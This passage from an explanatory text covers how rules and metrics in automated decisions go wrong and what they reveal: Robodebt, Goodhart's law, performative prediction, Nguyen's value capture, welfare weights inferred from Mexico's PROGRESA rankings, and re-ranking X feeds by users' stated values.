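Consistency is not enough, however. The chapter gives the example of a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes, a consistent rule that has nothing to do with winning races. Averaging similarly applied the same formula to everyone, but the formula did not measure what mattered under the law. Software may also fail to carry out the rule its designers intended. Robodebt's first online version sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

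The best argument for rules may be that people can inspect them and correct them all at once. Lawyers could show that averaging was wrong in principle, and after the government accepted this, it could identify and cancel hundreds of thousands of affected debts. If the same number of people had lost money through the private hunches of a thousand caseworkers, nobody could have found all the victims or explained what had gone wrong. Once HMRC restored the payroll check, it could likewise apply it to every earlier case.

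This advantage depends on outsiders being able to see the rule. Robodebt's notices did not explain how the department had calculated a debt, which made the flaw much harder to find. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and provide a clear route to review. It also recommended that the agency not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. That would change the default, because a slow review would then delay the agency's recovery of the money.

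Designers can also automate only the decisions that favour the person. HMRC's payroll check does this when it clears a parent who is evidently working in Britain, before anyone sends her a letter. If the check clears someone wrongly, an ineligible family may keep its benefit for longer. A person still needs to review the cases it doesn't clear before the payments stop.

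## How people and organisations adapt to the measure

Robodebt's averaging was wrong from the start, but other measures work well at first and fail later, because people change their behaviour once something depends on the result. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Students then ask questions for the marks, including some that waste the class's time. The teacher's first observation was correct, but the number of questions is now a poor guide to who is learning, and the class may learn less than before.

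### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions that existed when the data were collected. For example, asking questions went with learning as long as students got no marks for asking them.

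Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to damage the activity that it was supposed to track. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably had the idea before Goodhart. Campbell's law also claims more than Goodhart's, since it predicts damage to the process being measured, such as classroom teaching, as well as to the information the measure provides.

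A measure that becomes a target can lose some of its accuracy and still be better than the alternatives, and neither law predicts how much it will lose. Many people know only a later paraphrase, which Manheim attributes to Keith Hoskins and which overstates the problem: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

### Selection and gaming

Selecting people by a measure can give worse results than expected even when nobody adapts to it. Suppose a college admits students by a test score that is the sum of ability and luck, which vary equally and follow bell curves. Applicants who score one point above average are, on average, half a point above average in ability, and those who score three points above average are one and a half points above. The gap between score and ability therefore grows as the college becomes more selective. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that this happens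 with any inexact measure. The college still gets abler students by choosing higher scorers, but their ability is less exceptional than their scores.

The relationship between a measure and a goal may also change at the extremes. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Manheim points out that very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. A scout who learned from ordinary players that height matters and then recruited the tallest people in the country would be relying on the relationship where it is weakest.

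Both problems would arise even if the college and the scout kept their methods secret. But gaming happens only when people know or can guess what the organisation measures and have a reason to want a good result. In the usual example, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

Gaming and selection can produce the same bad result but need different remedies. Some people on X write posts that fish for replies, which is gaming. Others write sincerely about politics and get angry replies, and a ranking system that rewards replies promotes their posts too, which is selection. X's labels for posts that fish for replies address only the gaming.

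Manheim suggests defending against gaming by keeping the measure secret, randomising it, combining several measures, or choosing the measure after people have acted. If academics don't know which measures a tenure committee will use, they have less reason to focus on any one of them. He acknowledges that this raises problems of fairness and transparency. These problems are worse for a benefits office or a credit agency than for a tenure committee, because people need to know the rules to contest a decision. Combining several measures requires less secrecy, though people may learn to game the combination.

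People sometimes adapt to a measure by improving what it is meant to track. If a lender rewards people for paying their bills on time and they start to do so, they may become safer borrowers. An organisation can check for gaming by tracking a second measure that carries no reward. If grades that depend on students' questions rise while scores on an ungraded test of understanding stay flat, the students have probably learned to produce questions and little else.

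### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can change what people do even if they don't know about it. A bank that considers an applicant risky may charge her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions *performative* when they influence the outcome they are supposed to predict. Their paper *Performative Prediction* sets out a theory of what happens when an organisation keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced.

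Let θ stand for a model's settings, and D(θ) for the data that result when an organisation uses the model with those settings. Let ℓ be the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the organisation chooses. Here each model has its own data, so the relevant error is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

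A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest average loss of any model on the data its own use produces. Retraining it on those data would give the organisation the same model.

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin. An equivalent example is a video app that predicts who will watch football clips. Half of its viewers are football fans. If the app predicted a 50% chance for everybody, 70% of fans and 30% of the others would watch. But the app puts clips higher on the screen for people it predicts will watch, so each percentage point above 50% in a prediction raises the real chance of watching by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount. After each round, the developers retrain the model on what viewers did.

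| Round | Prediction for fans | Fans who watch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 74% |
| 3 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

The distance from 75% shrinks by a factor of five each time, and the predictions for other viewers settle at 25% in the same way. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Weakly enough means that ε < γ/β, where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how fast its slope can change.

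Without these conditions, the predictions may never settle, however often the model is retrained. For example, if all the users of a traffic app follow its suggestions and it predicts that a road will be clear, they all take that road and cause a jam. The developers retrain the app on the jam, so it predicts another one, everyone stays away, and the road is clear. The predictions alternate for ever, as in one of the paper's examples.

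The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that this theory assumes people's data change smoothly with the model, and doesn't model what people want. The theory is therefore very general, but it treats a borrower who hides a debt the same as one who repays it if their records change in the same way.

In the paper's credit-scoring simulation, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but assumed how applicants would change features such as their number of open credit lines. They also assumed that these changes would not affect who defaulted. The simulation therefore shows how retraining behaves under those assumptions, but it is not evidence of how real borrowers respond to a bank.

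### Why a stable model can be a bad one

In the football example, the stable model is perfectly calibrated but doesn't have the lowest performative risk. Its average squared error is 0.1875. A model that predicted 83% for fans and 17% for other viewers would have an average squared error of 0.1833, even though 77% of fans and 23% of the others would then watch. Its error is lower because its exaggerated predictions make the two groups behave more differently, and people are easier to predict when their chance of watching is further from 50%.

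The difference here is small, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are always close together if the loss is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to the model. With stronger responses, they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding a stable model end up at the one with the highest performative risk, which is the worst model available by the developer's own measure.

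A stable model can also be harmful when its predictions are perfect. Say that a group of borrowers would default 10% of the time at a low interest rate and 30% of the time at a high one, and that a bank charges the high rate whenever it predicts a risk above 20%. If the bank starts by predicting 30%, it charges the high rate, 30% of them default, and retraining confirms the prediction. If it starts by predicting 10%, it charges the low rate and confirms that prediction instead. Both models are stable and accurate, but the first one triples the number of defaults. (The theorem about a single stable model doesn't apply, because the bank's response jumps at the threshold.)

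The bank could retrain the first model for years without discovering its mistake, since it would have no data on how these borrowers do at the low rate. To get that data, it would have to offer the low rate to some of them at random. Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal the mistake. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such models are valuable.

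Researchers have since proposed other ways to retrain models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this work, describes one method that limits how much a model changes each time and another that protects under-represented groups. It also warns that methods for reaching stability may favour models with less variable data, which can increase bias. When the data are people's choices, less variation means that people behave more alike.

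### Making people easier to predict

The football model with the lowest error benefited from changing viewers' behaviour. A recommender could likewise benefit from changing viewers' tastes if its designers rewarded it for engagement over a long enough period.

Suppose an app makes 100 suggestions a month to a viewer with varied tastes. If the suggestions are varied, she watches 50 a month, or 600 a year. If they are all true crime, she gets bored and watches 40 a month for the first two months. By then she has lost interest in other programmes and got used to true crime, so she watches 65 a month for the next ten months, bringing the year's total to 730. A system rewarded month by month would start with variety, because she watches more of it at first, but a system rewarded for the whole year would choose true crime and narrow her tastes, even if nobody intended that.

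Developers can train a system to pursue such totals with *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries sequences of actions and repeats those that lead to more reward. Perdomo and colleagues note that any performative prediction problem can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem. X's published formula does not directly count how a user behaves next year. But platforms also test new versions of their systems to see whether users come back. A company that kept the versions with the best long-run results could select for changes in users' tastes, even if each version was optimised only for the next post.

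A simulation can show that a certain reward favours changing people, but the programmer decides how easily the simulated people change. Evidence about real people has to come from deployed systems. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X showed that ranking can change whom people follow, but it did not test whether they became easier to predict or whether the change improved the system's performance on its own objective.

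A platform could test both by randomly assigning users to one of two systems, one rewarded for short-run engagement and the other for long-run engagement. After several months, it could give both groups the same varied selection and compare how well one fixed model predicts each group's choices. It should also ask users what they want to watch, because narrower viewing might mean that someone has found what they like. People also often welcome changes in their tastes, as when a friend introduces them to jazz.

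### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) writes about people who adopt a measure as their own goal. He describes two friends of a relative, who wore Fitbits on a European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

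*Value capture*, as Nguyen defines it, begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings, often an institution, present them with a simplified version of those values, usually a number. That version, unadjusted, then comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. People can consent to this. For example, many buy a fitness tracker hoping it will motivate them.

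People can use a measure without undergoing value capture. Someone may aim for a number of steps each day, then ask herself after a few months whether she feels healthier, and drop the target if she doesn't. Nguyen calls this controlled use of a proxy. He contrasts it with *application capture*, in which people describe their values as they always did but apply them through the measure. For example, an academic may still say she cares about truth but judge every article she writes by its citations.

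Nguyen's main example is the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, schools had different missions, and some served poor communities nearby. The ranking formula gave no credit for such missions, and schools that kept to them fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their distinct missions. Nguyen thinks administrators may have kept their values and responded to bad incentives, whereas most prospective students seemed to care about the ranking itself. The evidence about students comes largely from online discussions, where people preoccupied with rankings may be more likely to post, so "most" may be too strong.

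Nguyen objects that people do better with values they have fitted to their own circumstances. He was miserable when he tried to climb harder and harder rocks, and happy once he aimed to climb gracefully. He could change that goal himself, but a Fitbit wearer can't change how the device counts steps.

He thinks a better metric would not solve this, because large institutions need measures that work the same way everywhere. He borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. In medieval England, a hide was the amount of land that could support a family, so it was larger where the soil was poor. Assessing a hide took local knowledge, so distant officials preferred the acre, which anyone can check but which doesn't show whether a family can live on the land.

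Helping to choose the measure doesn't remove the problem either. Nguyen describes, changing some details, how humanities staff at his university agreed to ask management for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted more creative work, but they left it out because they had no way to track it from year to year.

### What metrics do well

Nguyen thinks value capture is sometimes acceptable. Clear measures motivate people, help them overcome weakness of will, make decisions easier to explain to strangers, and let large numbers of people work together. He considers a shared, precise target worth the drawbacks for cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates, but sees much less to gain from a shared standard for fitness or family life. He proposes *value federalism*, in which people would pursue some values on a large scale and keep others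 for small groups or themselves, much as some laws are national and others local.

In an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, he adds that large datasets depend on standard categories, and that demanding data from institutions is a very effective way to fight bias and corruption. For example, nobody could have found the bias in the health-cost score without comparable records on thousands of patients.

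His case against standard values therefore seems stronger for a climber than for a benefits office. A climber can choose her own values, but two claimants with the same income have good reason to object if each office defines need differently. An office can still apply one rule to everybody and check from time to time whether the rule serves its purpose.

### Whether an organisation's aims have changed

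An organisation that pursues a number single-mindedly may have let the number replace its values, may have wanted what the number measures all along, or may be responding to rewards when it would rather do something else. Its current behaviour can look the same in all three cases, but its behaviour before the measure existed and after the rewards end should differ.

| Explanation | Did it put the same things first before the measure existed? | Would it continue if the rewards ended? |
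|---|---|---|
| The measure always matched its aims | Yes | Yes |
| It is responding to incentives | No | No |
| It adopted the measure as its aim | No | Yes |

An organisation's budgets and past decisions are better evidence of its earlier priorities than its mission statement. If a law school used to admit promising local students with low test scores and stopped when rankings appeared, the rankings did not match its earlier aims. To find out whether its aims also changed, a researcher would need to see what the school did when its rank no longer affected donations or applications.

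Such clean tests are rare. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's account of the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Governments became intent on improving their rank even though a higher rank brought no concrete reward. This looks like value capture, but governments may also want the prestige, which is a kind of reward.

An organisation may also change its aims for good reasons, such as new evidence or a new law. Under Nguyen's definition, this counts as value capture only if the organisation adopted the measure without modifying it. It therefore helps to know whether anyone debated the measure, adjusted it to local needs, or set a date to review it.

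Asking staff about their values may reveal little, because in application capture their answers stay the same. An organisation's response to learning that its measure conflicts with its stated goal reveals more. The maker of the health-cost score helped develop a different target, which suggests that it was using cost as a proxy under control, although it also had a reputation to protect.

Nguyen's essay describes a harder case, in which researchers building an AI system to make "good art" had trained it on Netflix data about hours of engagement. When he objected, they replied that they would use a better dataset if he could show them one. Nguyen thinks it very unlikely that such a dataset will ever exist. If the researchers never look for another way to judge art, hours of engagement will determine what their system makes, whatever they value themselves.

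## Inferring a system's values from whom it puts first

An organisation's past decisions are evidence of its priorities, but it is easy to misread why it put someone first. Suppose a city has a limited supply of free air conditioners and offers them first to people over 75. The same policy could come from a city that cares more about older people, one that cares about everybody equally and knows that heat is more dangerous for the old, or even one that cares less about older people. If heat is ten times as dangerous for an older woman as for a younger one, a city that counted the older woman's safety at a fifth of the younger one's would still put her first.

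Equal treatment can also hide favouritism. If the city drew lots, it would often pass over people in serious danger to help people who were merely uncomfortable.

*What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) sets out a method for telling whether a system ranks people highly because they would benefit more or because it gives them more weight. The method works backwards from a ranking to the weights it implies for people and outcomes, much as an outsider can work backwards from a threshold to the weights it implies for two kinds of error. It requires an estimate of how much each person would gain.

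### The value of helping one household

The method treats a ranking as if somebody had ordered households by the value of helping each one. For household i, that value is

ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (b₁Δvᵢ₁ + b₂Δvᵢ₂ + … + a)

- ΔSᵢ is the value that the policy implicitly places on helping household i.
- xᵢ is a list of the household's characteristics that the policy might care about, such as income.
- w(xᵢ) is the weight on households with those characteristics.
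- Δvᵢ₁ is how much help would change the first outcome for household i, such as its spending on food. Δvᵢ₂ is the same for the second outcome, and so on.
- b₁, b₂ and so on are the weights on those outcomes.
- a is the value of giving help regardless of its measured effects.

Household i should rank above household k if ΔSᵢ + εᵢ is greater than ΔSₖ + εₖ. The ε terms allow for mistakes in the ranking and errors in measurement.

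Suppose a rule ranks two households equally, although the first would gain 10 units from the benefit and the second 4. If there is one outcome and a is zero, 10 times the first household's weight must equal 4 times the second's. The rule therefore gives each unit of gain to the first household 0.4 times the weight it gives a unit of gain to the second.

The answer changes if the agency also values giving help for its own sake, perhaps because it thinks every poor household has a right to it. If giving help is worth 5 units in itself, the comparison is between 15 and 9, and the first household's relative weight rises to 0.6. At 100 units, the weight is about 0.95. An agency that treats people equally on principle could look biased to an analyst who assumed that only measured gains count.

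### From a ranking to its weights

Most rankings put one household above another, so a single comparison gives only an upper or lower limit on the relative weight of two groups. If a rural household that would gain 10 units ranks above an urban one that would gain 4, the weight on rural households is more than 0.4 of the weight on urban ones, so the system could favour either group. If another rural household that would gain 10 ranks below an urban one that would gain 6, the relative weight is also less than 0.6. With thousands of households, an analyst can narrow the range considerably.

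Comparing similar households shows how much weight a system gives each outcome. If it consistently ranks families whose children would become healthier above similar families who would mainly eat better, the ranking implies a high weight on health.

Real rankings contain inconsistencies, so Björkegren and colleagues look for the weights that make the whole ranking most probable. They treat it as a series of choices in which somebody picks the first household from the full list, then the next from those remaining. The probability of picking household i is

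exp(ΔSᵢ) / (sum of exp(ΔS) over all the households still on the list)

If only two households remain, with values of 2 and 1, the one with the higher value has a 73% chance of coming next. A computer tries different weights until it finds the ones that make the actual order most likely.

The calculation can't separate benefit from favour if the same characteristics determine both. An analyst could then set every outcome weight to zero and explain the entire ranking by favouritism. To rule this out, she needs households that would gain different amounts but are alike in every characteristic that might affect how much the policy favours them. She has to assume that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much the policy favours it, which economists call an *exclusion restriction*.

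If she isn't willing to make that assumption, she can fix some of the weights and estimate the others. For example, she could ask which weights on households would justify the ranking if health were the only outcome that mattered.

### Indigenous households in PROGRESA

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, which Mexico's government launched in 1997. The programme paid cash to poor households whose members regularly attended school or visited the doctor. Officials ranked households in poor villages by a poverty score based on income, housing, occupation, indigenous language and family structure.

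The government introduced the programme in stages and chose at random which villages would go first. Of the 506 villages studied, 320 began in 1998 and 186 in 2000, so researchers could measure the effect of the payments by comparing the two groups. Björkegren and colleagues considered three outcomes and estimated that the programme raised consumption spending per person by about 16% on average, reduced sick days by 0.17 a month per young child, and hardly changed the number of school days older children missed.

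They then predicted the effects for each of 7,767 households with children in both age groups. To satisfy the exclusion restriction, they assumed that officials did not care about a household's detailed mix of ages and sexes, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, although this mix helped predict how much the household would gain.

Indigenous households ranked higher than others with similar characteristics. If an analyst ignored benefits and tried to explain the ranking by favour alone, indigenous households would need a weight 83% higher than that of other households. But they also gained much more consumption from the payments. Once the researchers accounted for this, the implied weight on indigenous households was about 16% lower than on others, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 20% lower. (The paper gives the estimate as 17.4%, reading a difference in logarithms as a percentage.)

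The researchers also simulated a programme that weighted all households equally but kept the estimated weights on outcomes. Indigenous households got considerably more priority in that simulation than PROGRESA actually gave them. If the model is right, PROGRESA therefore did not favour indigenous households.

### Other households, and what residents wanted

In 2023, the researchers asked 429 residents of Mexico to choose between helping different kinds of households, and varied the amounts to find where each person was indifferent. The table compares the respondents' median answers with the weights implied by PROGRESA's ranking. The percentages come from converting the paper's logarithms, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

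| Household characteristic | Weight if benefit is ignored | Implied weight after accounting for benefit | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | +83% | −16% (−20 to −4) | +7% (6 to 7) |
| Half the income | +18% | +14% (10 to 18) | +5% (−9 to 21) |
| One more member | +12% | +11% (9 to 13) | +2% (−2 to 5) |
| Head ten years older | −18% | −15% (−19 to −10) | +4% (2 to 5) |
| Head finished middle school | −63% | −52% (−61 to −39) | −6% (−9 to −3) |

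Accounting for how much households benefit changes the weight on indigenous households far more than the other weights. PROGRESA's ranking still implies extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households, so differences in benefit do not explain all of its priorities.

Björkegren and colleagues describe the programme's weights as similar to residents' preferences. This is fair for the direction of the weights on income, household size and education, but their magnitudes differ greatly. The ranking implies that a household whose head finished middle school counts for about half as much as one whose head did not, whereas residents would reduce its weight by only 6%. Residents also slightly favoured indigenous households, as the researchers emphasise in their summary for a general audience, *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026). The survey took place more than two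 decades after the programme began, so it can't show what Mexicans wanted at the time.

The government revised the poverty score in 2003. Analyzed with the same method, the new score implied a weight about 6% higher for indigenous households than for other households, close to the weight residents later said they wanted.

The researchers also simulated a ranking based on residents' stated preferences. It gave indigenous households much higher priority, but average consumption rose by only about 1.4%, and sick days and missed school days fell slightly. The effects were small partly because the programme covered about 86% of the households in the sample, so reordering them could change who received money in relatively few cases.

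### Why schooling seemed to count for so little

Because parents decided how to spend the cash, an agency that trusted them completely would value giving them money but put no extra weight on how they spent it. A weight above or below zero on consumption, health or schooling therefore means the agency values that outcome differently from parents, which economists call paternalism.

PROGRESA's ranking implied that the programme valued consumption more than parents did. About 55% of the implied value came from making the payment regardless of its measured effects, and about 45% from higher consumption. Health and schooling together contributed less than 1%, although policy documents emphasised both.

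The programme made payments conditional on school attendance and medical visits, and about 99% of enrolled households met the conditions. Officials could have cared a great deal about schooling and pursued it through these conditions instead of the ranking. The analysis leaves the conditions out, so it reveals only the values implied by how households were ranked and does not show that officials were insincere.

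The extra weight on consumption also has more than one explanation. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that designers may have worried that parents spent too little on their children. But they acknowledge that a policy might instead favour needy households, which might also spend more of their payment on food. Without a good measure of need, an analyst can misread concern for the needy as a preference about spending.

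That is a serious possibility in PROGRESA, because the poverty score used family structure as a sign of poverty. The ages and sexes of a household's members could therefore affect its rank whether or not officials cared how those traits affected benefits. The researchers tried several other sets of characteristics and almost all their conclusions held, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a kind of need that nobody measured.

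### Outcomes left out of the calculation

Leaving an outcome out of the analysis amounts to assuming that the programme did not affect it or that nobody valued it. Suppose a council gives older people priority for home visits because the visits relieve loneliness. An analyst who measured only hospital admissions might find that older people gained little from the visits and conclude that the council favoured older people over others.

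The estimates for PROGRESA depend heavily on which outcomes the analysis includes. When Björkegren and colleagues left out consumption, their estimates were close to those from the ranking alone, and indigenous households again seemed to be strongly favoured. Families may also have invested part of the money, which could reduce consumption now and raise it later, but the main analysis does not count such investments.

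How an outcome enters the formula can change the implied weights. The main analysis uses the logarithm of consumption, so an extra peso counts for more in a poor household. When the researchers instead counted every peso equally, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, though still much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they used only each household's eligibility and not its exact rank.

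There is therefore fairly good evidence that larger benefits explain much of the priority given to indigenous households. The evidence that the programme gave them less weight than other households is weaker. An earlier abstract made that claim, but the published one concludes only that the programme "did not actually assign them a higher welfare weight".

### Estimating benefits on both sides of the cut-off

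An analyst needs to know how much people would have gained from help, including those who did not qualify for it. PROGRESA's trial varied which villages received payments, but only eligible households could enrol, so the researchers had to predict the benefits for ineligible households, about one in seven of the sample, from the results for eligible ones. They got similar results when they ranked only the eligible households.

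Predicting benefits for people outside a programme would be much riskier if it admitted only a few people. A hospital that offers extra care to the top 3% of patients could run a perfect trial among them and still know little about how the care would affect the other 97%. It would learn more from a small pilot that offered places at random to patients across the whole range. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that analysts without a trial could use other statistical methods or evidence from similar programmes, but the implied weights would then be only as reliable as the resulting estimates.

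The trial must also be large enough to show who benefits more than others. If estimates of individual benefit are mostly noise, even a ranking that closely follows true benefits will appear unrelated to them. The researchers repeated the analysis with a machine-learning method and with a correction for this kind of error, and the results changed little.

They also assume that helping each household costs the same, and that a payment's effect on other households doesn't depend on who receives it. The first assumption is reasonable here, since almost every household in the sample qualified for nearly the same amount. The second is uncertain because earlier research found that recipients shared money with neighbours, and the trial could not show whether some kinds of households shared more than others.

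### Why implied weights do not prove intent

In the example with gains of 10 and 4, the officials may have believed that both households would gain 7. If so, they would have valued the households equally but been wrong about the effects. The implied weight of 0.4 would then be an accurate description of the rule but not of the officials' motives.

PROGRESA's designers may never have compared benefits. They built the score by classifying households as poor or not poor based on income, then looking for characteristics that predicted the classification. Communities could review the resulting lists, and their reviews changed a few decisions. The score implies a weight for an indigenous family's welfare even if nobody chose that weight.

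An analyst can also attribute a weight to the wrong characteristic. If officials discriminate by race and the analysis omits race, their bias may look like a preference about income. Björkegren and colleagues therefore recommend including characteristics that people suspect of causing bias, even if they aren't in the official rules. A designer may also give little weight to a characteristic they consider important, such as reported income, because people can easily fake it.

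A 2021 draft of the paper was called *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value*, while the published title refers more cautiously to what policies value. To learn what officials intended, an investigator would need other evidence, such as minutes of the meetings where they chose the score. She could also show officials the implied weights and see whether they defend the weights or change the rule.

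### Applying the method to a commercial recommender

A video app ranks items separately for each viewer, whereas PROGRESA rationed one benefit among households. Because the items compete for places in each ranking, the weights on people would usually apply to the items' authors or sellers. The weights on outcomes would apply to viewers' enjoyment, sellers' income and the company's profit.

An outside analyst would first need the full list of candidates for each ranking, including items the viewer never saw, and would need to know how moving each item up or down changes those outcomes. Sales figures can't show this, because popular items are often near the top and people may buy them partly for that reason. Haupt (2026) explains in *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* that researchers estimate what would have happened under other rankings from random changes in exposure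 or natural variation that resembles them.

Companies can run such experiments. *Identifying Consumer-Welfare Changes when Online Search Platforms Change Their List* (2020) uses data from the travel site Expedia, which showed hotels and other listings in random order to some users and in its usual order to others. Outsiders could learn something similar with a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used to reorder posts on X, but they would see only the posts X had already selected.

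The analyst would have to measure more than clicks and sales. Suppose a shop ranks its own kettle above a rival's that customers like better. If she measures only customer satisfaction, the shop will seem to favour its own brand for its own sake. If she also measures profit, she may find that the shop would rank any kettle with the same margin just as high. Customers might object either way, but a rule against favouring the shop's own products would fix only a bias towards its brand, not one towards high margins.

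She also has to decide whether the company values the difference a recommendation makes or the total outcome. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an employer, who may want the applicants who will perform best even if the job would improve others more. A video app might likewise value every hour of viewing, including hours people would have watched anyway. The analyst would then use predicted total viewing to infer the app's priorities, but she would still need the effect of the recommendation to judge whether viewers benefit.

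The benefit of an item in a feed also depends on what ranks above it. A second video about the same football match is worth less to someone who has just watched the first. The PROGRESA model leaves out this effect, so an analyst would have to add it.

Researchers have tried simpler tests on commercial rankings. Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, examined Spotify's New Music Friday playlists from 2017, which human curators ranked. They consider a ranking biased against a type of music if songs of that type go on to do better than other songs with the same rank. Songs from independent labels did worse than major-label songs of the same rank, so the curators appeared to favour independent labels. There was also some evidence that they favoured women. According to a University of Minnesota summary, the findings apply only to this playlist.

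This test assumes that streams measure success. A curator who wanted to introduce listeners to unfamiliar artists would look biased, even if listeners appreciated the introductions. Major labels may also advertise their songs more, which could raise streams without making the songs more enjoyable.

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, use a broader standard that counts gains to both consumers and sellers. They call a ranking biased if it falls short of the highest achievable weighted sum of the two. A platform could in principle pass this test while giving consumers very little weight, so an analyst would still have to infer that weight to know whose interests came first. Reimers and Waldfogel tried their tests on data from Amazon, Expedia and Spotify, and expect the Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access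 to data to make such tests easy. Access will help most where a platform has varied its rankings, because it is hard to infer the effects of a different order from records of a single unchanging one.

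## Ranking by what people say they value

Designers can ask people what they value and build a ranking from the answers, instead of starting from one already in use. An analyst who works out the weights behind an existing ranking may find that nobody would defend them. On X, the ranked feed tended to promote posts that clashed with users' stated values, so a ranking built from those values could look very different from the current one.

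Stray and colleagues' synthesis of research on recommenders describes three sources of evidence about what a system should promote. Behavioural data is plentiful, but people click for many reasons. Survey answers are more direct, but a platform can survey only a few of its users and can't survey them often. Human raters can label what a post contains, but they are expensive. Ranking by stated values requires both survey answers and labels, and language models have made it more practical by labelling posts in large numbers.

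### From a questionnaire to a feed

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that re-ranks a user's X feed by the values its posts express. They used the 19 values in Schwartz's theory, which arranges them in a circle so that neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for all people, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. The researchers wanted a theory that covers such conflicts because a feed can promote some values only by giving others less room.

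The researchers first find out a user's priorities, from either a questionnaire or a set of sliders. These become weights between −1 and 1, where a negative weight means that the user wants to see less of a value. The language model GPT-4o then labels how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 (not at all) to 6 (strongly). With w for a weight and v for a label, a post's score is

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

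The system sorts posts by score and keeps X's order when scores tie. X's formula is also a weighted sum, but it weights predicted actions instead of values.

In this invented example, a user gives caring a weight of 1 and is deciding what weight to give achievement.

| Post | Caring label | Achievement label | Score if achievement has a weight of −0.5 | Score if achievement has a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
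| Fundraiser for a sick neighbour | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Nurse wins an award | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Colleague gets promoted | 0 | 6 | −3 | 3 |

With the positive weight, the nurse's award ranks first, although the fundraiser expresses more caring. Scores add up across values, so a post that expresses several values fairly strongly can outrank one that expresses the user's favourite value most strongly.

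A label of 0 covers both posts that contradict a value and posts unrelated to it. If a user cares only about tradition, a post that mocks her religion and a photograph of a cat both score 0, and they appear in the order X gave them. The system also chooses only from posts that X has already selected for the user, so it cannot promote a value that those posts do not express.

### Whether people recognised their feeds

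Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether users could tell that the re-ranking had worked. In March 2025, 141 X users in the United States answered a 57-question survey about their values. Each then saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed side by side. One showed 20 posts in X's order, and the other showed the top 20 of about 270 posts, ranked by one value the participant considered important. Participants chose which feed contained more content reflecting that value, and they did this four times with different values.

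Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, and 36.8% of them were right all four times, compared with about 6% if everyone had guessed. They recognised feeds ranked by caring 89.7% of the time, but feeds ranked by freedom of action only 62.0%. For avoiding upsetting other people, they did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that some values are hard to explain to people who have never heard of the theory, and that X's ranking may already favour others, such as novelty, so feeds ranked by those values look less different from the usual feed.

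In the second experiment in July 2025, 250 people set their own weights with sliders and watched their feed change. Everyone saw all 19 sliders but could move only up to one, two, three, four, five or all of them, depending on their group. They then tried to pick out the feed that used their settings, again in four trials with new posts. They chose correctly in 63.4% of trials overall. The rate was 72.6% for people who had changed one slider and 61.5% for those who had changed more than one.

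People would be right 50% of the time by guessing, so these figures are higher than the actual recognition rate. If people in each trial either recognised the feed or guessed, they recognised it about 52% of the time in the first experiment, 45% with one slider, and 23% with several.

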